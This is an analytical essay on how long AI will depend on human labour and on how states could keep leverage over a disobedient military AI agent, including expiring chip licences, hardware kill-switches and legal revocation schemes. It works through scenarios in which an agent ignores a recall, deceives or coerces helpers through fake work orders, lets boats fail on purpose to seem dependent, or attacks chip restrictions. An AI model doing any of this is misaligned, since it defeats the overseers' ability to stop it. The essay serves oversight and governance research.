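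Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, by early 2036. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance below 10 percent within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee attribute most of this gap to their different views about robots and factories.

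Lee reasons partly from his own reporting. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's delivery robots, which carry lunches along pavements at four miles an hour, seemed about to spread everywhere. The robots worked and needed no great breakthrough. The company has grown a lot since then, but most places still have no delivery robots. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes this argument more broadly, noting that technologies such as domestic electrification and container shipping needed more than fifty years of large-scale use to reshape the economy.

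This history is a good reason to doubt that robots will soon replace workers everywhere. It is weaker evidence about the AI industry, because Starship's robots earned thin margins, while AI companies have plenty of money and need more chips than their suppliers can make.

### Hands, elbows and factories

Companies already make humanoid robots, but the robots do little useful work. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software, in which case better AI could quickly make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it.

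Brooks has argued that engineers lack sensors that can record what a hand feels, so they cannot collect the data to train a robot. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* reports Brooks's prediction that today's humanoids will be "long gone" in 15 years, and quotes another roboticist who disagrees. Lee concedes that clumsy robots could do most jobs if they were cheap and reliable, though people might first have to fit machines with bigger knobs.

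Durability may therefore matter more than dexterity. Lee imagines a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. The number of robots working at any time is roughly yearly output multiplied by working life in years. If factories made 10 million a year and each lasted five years, 50 million would be at work. If each lasted a week without repair, about 190,000 would be at work.

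Producing enough robots looks like a smaller obstacle. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, mostly for research and marketing, and that production was doubling every six months from a tiny base. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gear units that lower a motor's speed to increase its turning force. Current supplies of reducers would support about 500,000 humanoids a year. If useful robots caused a surge in demand at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

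Lee thinks replacing human workers would require 100 million to a billion robots, and that reaching that number would take 10 to 20 years from the first good prototype. If annual output grew by half each year after 2030, total production would pass 100 million around the end of 2034 from a starting rate of 10 million a year, or in mid-2037 from 3 million. That is seven to ten years after the surge began, slightly faster than Lee's range. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help to build robots, which would speed up production further. So manufacturing alone does not justify a fifty-year forecast. It is harder to predict when somebody will build a robot worth making in such numbers.

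Cotra also thinks a very capable AI might skip humanoid robots and direct laboratory work on tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find something, but suspects it would take decades. These machines have no production trend to extrapolate, so this route mostly makes the forecasts more uncertain.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

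Chip plants also depend on tacit knowledge, which workers have but have never written down. In Taiwan, thousands of people each know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants.

Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge before anyone vanishes, because chip plants cannot keep up with demand. Cotra adds that future AI may learn new jobs much faster, doing them badly at first and then improving by trial and error. Lee doubts that automation would speed up the plants much, because they have probably automated most of the routine work already and keep people for when a machine breaks.

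Lee's thought experiment is a better objection to a sudden takeover than to a gradual one, because an AI that had worked beside the engineers for five years would have seen many of the breakdowns. But people would notice chip plants running without staff, so governments should have some warning.

### How many people would still be needed

Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. She would like someone to count them properly and track the number each year. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough to sustain an AI.

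Cotra describes a halfway stage in which people wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces do simple physical jobs while the AI supplies all the expertise. Lee expects this to be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thinks it would take far more than the thousand people Cotra suggests, because many jobs are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1 percent of the work, that person has to be in Chile. Lee thinks the total across every mine, logging site and telephone pole could easily be in the millions.

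### Would an AI doom itself by killing its suppliers?

The research group AI Impacts finds this dependence reassuring. It argues that an AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working, because nobody would be left to run the grid, make replacement parts or build its chips. The AI could try to learn this work afterwards, but its survival would depend on skills it had never tested. Testing them beforehand would risk discovery, because people are much more likely to notice an AI practising chip manufacture than one hiding its intentions.

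The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so needs to survive. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without such goals might destroy itself along with everyone else, though such an AI would have less reason to seek power.

The main reply is that an AI would need only enough chips in stock to last until it had built a working chip plant. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts post similarly says that an AI would certainly need people for some time, and that the useful question is how long. AI Impacts gives chips a life of five to seven years, and the failure rates reported earlier suggest that a site with plenty of spares could last longer. If everyone were dead, an AI with robots could also take chips from every other data centre.

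Electricity would run short much sooner, because the grid needs constant attention. But a small AI population could do without the grid. The 53-kilowatt planner described earlier could run on roughly 660 ordinary solar panels, with a total rating of about 265 kilowatts, plus batteries for the night. This assumes the panels average 20 percent of their rated output. The AI would still need robots good enough to connect the panels, repair them and eventually build a chip industry. The AI Impacts argument is therefore strong if the AI has no robots, but fairly weak if it has a few thousand good ones.

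### What a military agent can do without

The agent in the strait only needs to keep enough boats running until it has finished its job, which might take days or weeks. It does not need to make chips or multiply, and if it has stocks, it does not need to mine quartz during that time.

A military AI agent also starts with human helpers, since it may already send work orders to mechanics and fuel crews. A persuasive civilian AI would have to recruit people one by one. If the navy recalls the fleet but nobody tells the depot, the crews may keep filling tanks in good faith. The agent could also pay contractors or threaten people with its weapons, but a routine work order would attract less attention.

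AI Impacts doubts that an AI could persuade or enslave everyone it needed, since those people are spread around the world. That objection is much weaker when the helpers are a dozen people in one workshop. Suppose each helper has a 5 percent chance of noticing a problem and reporting it. With 12 helpers, the chance that nobody reports it is 54 percent (0.95¹²). With 100, it is 0.6 percent. People in the same workshop talk to each other, so their chances are not independent, but the need for many helpers clearly protects the state. A navy could cheaply improve its odds by letting every support crew check orders over the separate channel it would use for a shutdown.

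### Robots on the last few miles

Ukraine has gone furthest in using machines to deliver supplies under fire. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. Most were simple supply runs. Small Russian drones have made the area near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, so robots carry ammunition, food and water in and bring the wounded out.

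Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that robots handle up to 90 percent of deliveries in one Ukrainian regiment. A battalion commander quoted in EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026) puts the share at about 80 percent for a whole corps. Both figures cover only the last stretch to the front, and trucks still bring the supplies to distribution points in the rear.

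People also steer most of the robots remotely. Bidochko cites a robot maker's estimate that no more than 1 percent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Autonomy is harder on the ground than in the air because ground robots have to cross craters, mud and rubble. People still do most of the loading and unloading by hand, and researchers at the KSE Institute list automating this work among the near-term priorities.

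Many of Ukraine's ground robots never arrive, and an officer quoted in Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* says that in some conditions they fail four times out of five. One brigade told a manufacturer in late 2025 that it was losing two to five a day, which means 60 to 150 replacements a month. Ukraine ordered more than 22,000 ground robots in the first seven months of 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*, so it can absorb such losses, but an AI agent cut off from the factories could not.

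Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that the losses pushed Russia back to using soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs. However, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) notes that the General Staff's own count is only 3,213 since 2022. If Ukraine's account is right, Russia kept its supplies moving by sending people, which an AI agent without people to send could not do.

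Supply robots can even give the state a new way to stop supplies. A robot that drives 20 km at 15 km/h needs over an hour of steady control each way, and many crews rely on Starlink for it. A state that could no longer order its truck drivers to stop might still be able to cut the robots' link. Ukrainian developers are working on robots that can finish a trip on their own, which would remove this option.

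### Fuel, repairs and new drones

At sea, the best-documented step is a refuelling test by DARPA. *NOMARS At-Sea Demo* describes the Defiant, a 180-foot ship with no room for a crew. In September 2025 it took on water rather than fuel through a refuelling probe, with nobody aboard. The system still relies on people aboard the refuelling vessel. The test did not cover ammunition, so an armed version would still need some way to reload.

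The ships discussed earlier go about a month between engine services. DARPA designed the Defiant to spend up to a year at sea without human help, but it has not yet done so. Its first ocean voyage lasted five days, and engineers spent the following winter making it more reliable.

Repair on land still depends heavily on people. Ukrainian brigades keep workshops of 10 to 12 engineers inside their drone battalions, according to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. The engineers diagnose faults, make spare parts on the spot and change radio frequencies when Russia finds a new way to jam them. A Lithuanian repair vehicle carries two technicians, a 3D printer and welding equipment, and can work alone for two days. Both arrangements free a unit from distant factories for a while, but they also make it depend on a few skilled people, whom a state could withdraw and an agent could try to win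 over. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* reports continuing shortages of spare parts.

Armies can also build drones close to where they use them. PoliticsGeo's *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War* attributes this partly to the long hold on American aid in 2024, from which Ukraine learned not to rely on weapons that might arrive late. It puts output of first-person-view drones at several thousand in 2022 and a projected five million in 2026. Denain and Rivière note that production grew out of small workshops with no proper factories. Scattered workshops would be harder for a state to shut than one large plant. But people assemble the drones, and an agent that seized a workshop could make only as many as the workshop's stock of imported parts allowed.

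### Which milestone ends which leverage

| Milestone | People still needed in late 2026 | Leverage it would end | Observation that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuelling without crews | Crew of the refuelling ship | Recalling the fuel crews | Uncrewed tankers keep a patrol at sea for months |
| Robotic delivery from depot to weapon | Loaders, truck drivers and remote operators | Ordering supply troops to stop | A unit fights for a month and nobody handles its ammunition |
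| Repair by machines | Workshop engineers | Withdrawing the mechanics | A fleet stays ready for months with no people in its workshops |
| Drones built from local parts | Assembly workers and foreign component makers | Embargoes on drones and components | Automated workshops keep up their output long after imports stop |
| Full self-sufficiency | Perhaps tens of millions worldwide | Every threat to withhold supplies | Mines, chip plants and power stations run and expand without staff |

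Ukraine is closest to robotic delivery, and even there people do the loading and most of the driving.

Passing one of the first three milestones would force the state to cut supplies further up the supply chain. If uncrewed tankers refuelled the boats in the strait, the navy could no longer recall the fuel crew. It could still refuse to fill the tankers, but that would take longer to work because they might already hold a month's fuel. If the agent also controlled the depot, the navy would have to stop deliveries to the depot, which would take longer still and give the agent more time to finish its job. In a short war, a state could lose its useful leverage over the agent once machines handled fuel, ammunition and routine repairs, even if Lee is right that full self-sufficiency is fifty years away.

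A software update that let supply robots drive themselves might make thousands of operators unnecessary within a week. A navy would be wise to delay the update until it had another way to stop the fleet.

Cotra's count of the people an AI still needs would be hard to make for the whole world but fairly easy for one fleet. The navy could send the support crews away for 30 days, keep the boats on patrol and record how many still worked at the end. If 35 of the 40 did, threatening to withdraw the crews would achieve little in a month-long war, but if only five did, the crews would still give the navy real leverage. An agent could let its boats break down on purpose to look dependent, so engineers would need to inspect the failed boats to find out why they had stopped.

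## Chip designs that need renewed permission to run

As machines take over refuelling, loading and repairs, a state has fewer things it can withhold. Processors do not make up for this loss, because a delivered chip can run for years without its maker's involvement. Some engineers want chips to have expiring licences, so that a processor would need continued approval to keep running, as a Starlink terminal does.

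Most of the designers want to stop export-controlled chips from working if they are smuggled, or to let rival governments check each other's AI projects for compliance with treaties.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a dead man's switch, in which the chip is off by default and runs only while new approvals keep arriving. Disconnecting the chip eventually stops it, which engineers call failing closed. A remote off-switch would be simpler, but it would fail open, meaning that the chip keeps running without approval. An owner could therefore defeat it by keeping the chip offline in a shielded room that blocks the signal.

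### How a chip renews its licence

In Petrie's design, a renewal has five steps:

1. The chip generates a long random number, and its owner sends the number to the authority that grants permission.
2. If the authority approves, it uses a secret private key to sign a licence for that number.
3. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into its circuits.
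4. If the signature is genuine and the number is right, the chip adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the chip stops until another licence arrives.

The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power.

The random number stops an owner from reusing an old licence. If a million chips each had 10,000 separate licence checkers, and each checker received two licences a day for five years, the total would be about 36 trillion licences. A 128-bit random number has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new number matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

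The public key can verify a signature but cannot create one, so someone who takes the chip apart and reads the key still cannot forge a licence.

Petrie leaves open who should grant permission, but suggests a national regulator or a group of countries. *Resourced Authority* (2026) points out that whoever holds the signing key controls the chips in practice, so the choice of key holder matters as much as the circuit design.

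### Three ways to build the control

In a survey of such proposals, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares three designs.

Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each would check licences independently and do a small but essential part of the chip's normal work, such as sending data left or right. Without a licence, the blocks would stop doing that work and the chip's calculations would fail.

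A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 per block. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the cost of 10,000 blocks would be

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 percent of the chip

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block are enough once designers add protection against attackers who infer a circuit's secrets from its power use or disturb the circuit to cause errors. Petrie's main design stores no secrets on the chip, so it needs little protection against power measurement, but protection against deliberate errors would still take space. Even if each block needed ten times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up 5 percent of the chip, and 1,000 blocks would take up 0.5 percent.

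*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), which would put the control in a second processor beside the AI chip. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this guarantee processor, which could inspect it and encrypt what went out. A tamper-resistant enclosure would surround both. Breaking in would erase the secret keys inside and could also blow tiny fuses to permanently disable the AI chip.

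FlexHEG is more flexible than a plain licence because its rules are software. The processor could limit the size of a training run, for example, or let a model run only on approved machines. The people entitled to change the rules might be the chip's owner or a group of governments. The processor could also block the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update every three months. (Firmware is the low-level software that runs a device.)

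Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest building the guarantee processor into the network card that connects an AI chip to other servers. Data already passes through this card, and a company other than the chip's maker can supply a replacement card. They would like the processor to be powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which would require about 0.5 percent as much computing power as the whole chip has.

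Putting all the protection in one place makes it easier to strengthen, but a single break-in then defeats all of it. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through a second processor.

The H100 already has performance counters that track its calculations, memory use and data transfers. Engineers could add logic that compares these counts with a maximum set by a licence. This would be the cheapest of the three designs because most of the parts exist. Ansari considers it the weakest because Nvidia built the counters to help programmers find faults and made them accessible through firmware. The counters might be good enough for a regulator dealing with cooperative cloud companies, but Ansari prefers the enclosed processor for treaties between rivals.

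### Offline licensing

In offline licensing, the chip checks the licence itself and the owner can deliver a new one on a memory stick, so the chip does not need a permanent internet connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a firmware update could add to existing chips.

Each licence in this version is a small file with a serial number. It identifies one chip and sets how many clock cycles the chip may run. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip stores the highest serial number it has used and rejects any licence whose number is not higher.

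To enforce licence renewal, the chip must reject firmware that its maker has not signed, block a return to older firmware that lacks the licence check, and have some memory that an attacker cannot easily rewrite. Nvidia's documents suggest that the H100 has all three security features, though Petrie could not tell how much of the protected memory was free to record used licences.

A chip could slow down rather than stop when its licence expires. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which the chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance, so a calculation that normally takes an hour would take just over four days. But 100 expired chips could together do about as much as one licensed chip, if their owner could divide the work among them. RAND compares the idea to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for customers who pay.

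### Finding a chip by signal delay

An authority might also want to know where a chip is before renewing its licence. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply from the chip proves that it is nearby.

A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its private key and returns. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. The true distance is usually much shorter, because signals move more slowly in optical fibre and network equipment adds delays. Timing the replies to several servers narrows down the chip's location.

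An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. The method can therefore show that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far away. A sensible rule would require owners to prove that their chips are in a permitted area and treat a late reply as a failure to prove it.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that honest owners could use such checks to show cheaply that they had not passed their chips to a banned buyer. Ansari cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, and that the system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

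A chip that has to prove its identity needs a private key, and that key is the weak point. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, for example by having a computer close to the server answer in its place. Petrie's security blocks avoid this problem because they only check signatures.

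### Stopping a chip and reporting on it

Some of these mechanisms can stop a chip, while others only give an authority information about it.

| Mechanism | What it can report | Can it stop or slow the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Security blocks | Little beyond a request for renewal | Yes, when the allowance runs out |
| FlexHEG | Detailed facts about the chip's work | Yes, if its rules include enforcement |
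| Performance counters | How much work the chip has done | Only with added licence logic |
| Offline licensing | Which licences the chip has used, if it can sign a record of them | Yes, completely or to 1 percent |
| Signal delay | How far away the chip could be | Only if a licence depends on the answer |
| Signed software records | Which programs and data the chip loaded | No |

Signed software records come from trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can confirm which software is running in them. Petrie and Aarne note that a developer who wanted to break a rule could run other software without the recording system. The records can be used to confirm that permitted work took place, but not to stop a developer from doing forbidden work.

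An authority can give such a report more force by making the next licence depend on it. A developer who refused to hand over the records could then use the chips only until the current licence ran out.

The choice also affects what kind of enclosure a chip needs. If the aim is only to catch cheating, a seal that shows damage may be enough, provided inspectors visit. To control future use, the enclosure has to disable the chip before an intruder can get past the controls.

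### How close the designs are to use

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Some appear at more than one level because they have an easy version and a hard one.

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Suspending cloud accounts, inspecting data centres, monitoring their power use |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Signal-delay checks in software, chip registries |
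| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without working prototypes | Counting a chip's calculations securely, FlexHEG, built-in off-switches, licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties |

Most of the controls that governments could use today work through companies and buildings. The built-in controls that could stop a chip from running all need more research. A government that can already close a cloud account or enter a data centre therefore has little need to wait for them. Built-in controls would be most useful for chips that the government cannot reach.

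Ansari based these ratings on published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Petrie was more optimistic about offline licensing in 2024, estimating that a firmware prototype would take three months, a sturdier version six months, and deployment perhaps a year. Two years later, Ansari still put hardware-enforced licences in the research category. These judgements are compatible because Petrie's quick version would not withstand a determined physical attack.

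The most cited timetable comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS. It estimates that leading chip companies could develop adequate protection in as little as 18 months, but might need up to four years. Ansari adds four years for the new chips to become common enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If companies started in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

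Petrie and Aarne reach a similar figure for FlexHEG using a different method. They allow one to four years to change all the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for developing the most advanced AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. But chips too old for that work may still be good enough for many other jobs.

Additions to existing hardware could be faster. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to chips already in use. CNAS also favours working in stages, starting with firmware licences on exported chips, then moving to enclosures that reveal tampering and later to ones that prevent it.

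Some parts of these designs have reached testing. By April 2025, a FlexHEG prototype was measuring a chip's power use in fine detail. Such measurements can help show what kind of work a chip is doing, but they cannot stop that work.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026) used a detailed software simulation of Nvidia's A100 to test circuits that slow a chip by restricting its memory system instead of its computing units. Cutting the chip's large shared cache, which stores frequently used data, to an eighth of its size made an AI model up to 80 percent slower at reading a prompt but hardly affected how fast it wrote an answer. Making the same cache eight times slower to respond reduced writing speed by 80 percent but barely changed reading speed. An authority would therefore need both controls to slow both reading and writing.

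The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and the added circuits were tiny. Ma and Forzani did not test whether anyone could break a real chip's protections, because they assume that nobody can alter the hardware. They also leave open how a chip would know when to slow down. But their results suggest that an expired licence could slow a chip instead of stopping it completely, and an authority might be more willing to use this milder restriction.

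### Could someone tamper with the chip?

A chip's owner has physical access to it and can take as long as needed to attack it. Ansari divides likely attackers into companies trying to avoid the rules, well-funded groups such as smugglers, and governments with specialist laboratories. Companies would mostly look for software flaws, which good firmware protection can prevent. The other two could attack the circuits themselves, and the security features on today's H100 were not designed to resist such attacks.

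Petrie proposes making the attacker succeed thousands of times. If someone has to alter 5,000 blocks on a chip, and each alteration has a 99.9 percent chance of leaving the chip undamaged, the chip has only a 0.7 percent chance of surviving all of them (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). The attacker would then have to start again on the next chip.

This calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently. If they share a design error, or if someone breaks their signature method, a single discovery could defeat every block on every chip. Petrie would therefore mix several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography. One such block would hold 10,000 secret binary digits and require 50 of them, chosen at random, at each licence renewal. After 100 renewals, an eavesdropper would know at most half the digits and would still have to guess about 25 of the next 50. Trying all 2²⁵ combinations, or about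 34 million, would take roughly a year at one guess a second.

Banks and governments already use enclosures to protect cryptographic equipment from tampering. Petrie and Aarne found four products on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such devices. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. It is unclear whether any would withstand an attack by a government laboratory. An enclosure for an AI chip would also have to let out far more heat.

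A government might do better to interfere at the factory, where one hidden change could affect a whole production run. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips to look for such changes. If 1 percent of chips have been altered, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one, but the inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, conclude that chip makers need several layers of protection because no single technique is enough.

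Ansari thinks the controls do not have to be perfect. For companies and smugglers, cheating only has to cost more than complying. For governments, cheating has to leave evidence that inspectors can find later, as with inspections for misuse of nuclear material. This is a reasonable standard for a treaty, where exposure is a penalty, but it is less reassuring if a few hours of unauthorised use could do serious harm.

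Ma and Forzani consider a different attacker, an AI model that tries to remove the restrictions on the chip it runs on. The model may have wide access to the computer's software, but it cannot open an enclosure or edit a circuit without help from a person or a robot. With such an attacker, firmware flaws and careless handling of the signing keys are probably greater dangers than laboratory equipment.

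### What about chips without licences?

Licences on new chips do not restrict older chips that lack such controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that these older chips will stay in use for a long time, but that their share will shrink as new ones arrive. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and every new chip needed a licence to run, the share that could run without one would fall to about 6 percent after four years.

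But the number of unlicensed chips would fall much more slowly than their share. At the loss rate of 9 percent a year from the Llama 3 figures, 69 percent of the old chips would still work after those four years. That would leave 690,000 of every million unlicensed chips, far more than enough for anyone who needs only 32. The reply is therefore much stronger for training the largest new models than for running a model that has already been trained. Petrie's security blocks have the same limit, since their main purpose is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more.

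A firmware update could bring some old chips into the system, but their owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips. This would work on companies that expect to keep buying chips, but not on owners who already have enough of them.

Owners could also stockpile licences. In the firmware design, an authority can issue several in advance, so an owner could save them and keep the chip running after the authority stopped issuing more. The authority could prevent this by sending new licences only after receiving a signed record that the chip had used its old ones. Petrie's later design makes stockpiling harder, because each licence must match a number that the chip has just generated.

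### Who holds the signing keys?

Anyone who stole the authority's private key could issue unlimited licences without touching any chips. Replacing the key would be difficult in Petrie's security-block design, because the matching public key is a permanent part of the circuit. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage.

Petrie would also divide the power to sign among several organisations. Suppose there are five key holders, any three of whom can approve a licence, and a thief has a 10 percent chance of stealing each key. The chance of stealing at least three is 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent if a single key were enough. This assumes the thefts are independent, which they would not be if all five key holders used the same faulty equipment.

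Requiring more signatures makes theft harder but accidental renewal failures more likely. If each of five signers has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable when a licence is due, renewal fails 0.9 percent of the time when three signatures are required and 41 percent of the time when all five are. Lost keys would be worse, since chips that needed them could never run again. Petrie recommends backup copies in different places, licences that last long enough to cover a communications failure, and emergency delivery by satellite or by hand.

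Countries that import chips may object to the arrangement because a foreign key holder could shut down part of their economy. Ansari considers this a bigger obstacle to remote disablement than the engineering. Shared control by several governments might make the system more acceptable, but any group of them large enough to block a renewal could still stop the chips.

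## Would chip permissions hold a military agent?

Expiring licences would restrain the agent in the strait only if its own processors needed them to run. Its force uses several kinds of chip, from those in the servers that plan the patrols to the small processors that steer each boat, and most proposals would require licences only for the server chips.

### Which chips would need permission

FlexHEG's designers aim it mainly at data centres. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think governments could probably exempt consumer chips, because anyone hoarding enough of them to build a large cluster would be easy to notice. They accept that people would still get small amounts of computing outside the system. That is reasonable for a treaty on training the most powerful models, but an agent running a patrol boat needs only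 one small processor.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, is narrower still.

| Chip | FlexHEG proposals | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's GPUs in a US data centre | Could need a licence | Not covered |
| Planner's GPUs exported to an ally | Could need a licence | Needs a check that nobody has diverted it |
| AI processor on a boat or drone | Only in a speculative extension | Not covered |
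| Cheap chips for motors, sensors and radio | Not covered | Not covered |

If the state let the planner's licence lapse, the boats would still carry on with their last orders, because nothing on board would need permission to keep running.

### Extending FlexHEG to weapons

Aarne and Petrie consider putting FlexHEG devices in drones and other military systems for arms control. Two states might want to prove to each other that their drones need human approval before attacking, or that the drones respect certain laws of war. If a device only reported on the drone, the owner could stop the reporting at any moment. A device that enforced a rule could bind the drone's future behaviour, though Aarne and Petrie call this idea "still quite speculative".

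One difficulty is writing a rule that a chip can check. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could tell whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. An expiring licence avoids this problem because the chip only has to check a signature and count down. Such a licence should therefore be easier to implement than most of the military uses they discuss.

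They also ask how to stop an army from replacing the restricted chip with an ordinary one once war begins. An agent would find this harder than an army would because it can't physically replace the chip, but it might send a mechanic a routine work order that falsely lists the processor as faulty. The navy could build its missile launchers to accept commands only from a chip that proves its identity, so a replacement would not work. But if licences expired during a battle and boats were lost, commanders might themselves order the chips replaced.

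Aarne and Petrie discuss control within a country only in a footnote. They note that if a country's armed forces consisted largely of AI, whoever controlled the AI would in effect control the country. Hardware guarantees could then help protect the chain of command and democratic control of the military. By the same reasoning, the office that issues licences would be extremely powerful.

A more recent proposal deals with authority rather than hardware. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes an Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which a registry ties each AI system to one or more people or organisations that are legally responsible for it. Digital legal documents set out what the system may do, and software checks these documents as the system acts. The paper's definition of an AI agent covers autonomous drones, weapons and any copies an agent makes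 of itself. The plan includes a "legal kill switch" that ends an agent's authority.

AULA could be more precise than a chip licence. In the strait, the government could cancel the boats' authority to patrol but still let them sail home, whereas an expired chip licence might leave them drifting. The registry would also record which officer had approved the mission. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible official could not approve an agent's deployment without a way to limit and revoke its authority, which gives ministries a legal reason to build one in.

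But an agent that ignores a recall can also ignore a cancelled document. The document would have to be checked by something the agent cannot alter, such as the missile launcher or the fuel pump, which would not operate without a valid document. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, which Blycha and colleagues mention, does something similar for software agents by using separate hardware to quarantine any agent that tries to leave its permitted area. Blycha and colleagues list defence use among the limits of their own architecture.

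### How long should a licence last?

If the navy did license the chips on its boats, three days of jamming would disable a loyal force with one-day licences for at least two days. With thirty-day licences, the force could keep operating through the jamming, but a disobedient agent could run for up to thirty days after the state refused to renew.

The conflict is hard to avoid because a chip receives no licence whether the licence was refused or the signal was jammed. A licence that lasts long enough to keep a loyal force operating through three days without contact will also keep a disobedient one operating for three days.

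Renewing early reduces the waste. A force is guaranteed to survive an outage only if its licence lasts at least as long as the outage plus the time between renewals. If the boats renew every six hours, a licence of three and a quarter days is enough to survive three days of jamming. If they renew only once a week, they need a ten-day licence, and a disobedient agent might keep operating for all ten days.

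Frequent renewal also makes accidental failures almost harmless. If a licence lasts three and a quarter days and the chip tries to renew it every six hours, at least twelve attempts in a row must fail before the chip stops. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of failing, the chance of all twelve failing would be one in a trillion. Jamming is the main danger because it makes all twelve fail together.

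An invented example shows how a navy might choose a licence length. Suppose a force loses contact 20 times a year, and the outages last one day on average and follow an exponential distribution, so long ones are much rarer than short ones. The force renews its licence so often that it is nearly full when an outage begins. A licence of *T* days then leaves an obedient force disabled for 20*e*^(−*T*) days a year. Suppose also that the agent has a 1 percent chance each year of becoming disobedient, and that a day of disobedience does as much harm as 100 days without the force. The expected yearly harm from disobedience is then 0.01 × 100 × *T*, which equals *T* days without the force.

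| Licence length | Days a loyal force is disabled each year | Expected harm from disobedience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7.4 | 1 | 8.4 |
| 3 days | 1.0 | 3 | 4.0 |
| 7 days | 0.02 | 7 | 7.0 |
| 30 days | Almost 0 | 30 | 30 |

The best licence length here is about three days, or about six if outages lasted two days on average. It also depends on the chance of disobedience, which nobody has a good estimate of. A ministry that put that chance at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent would choose a licence of a little over five days.

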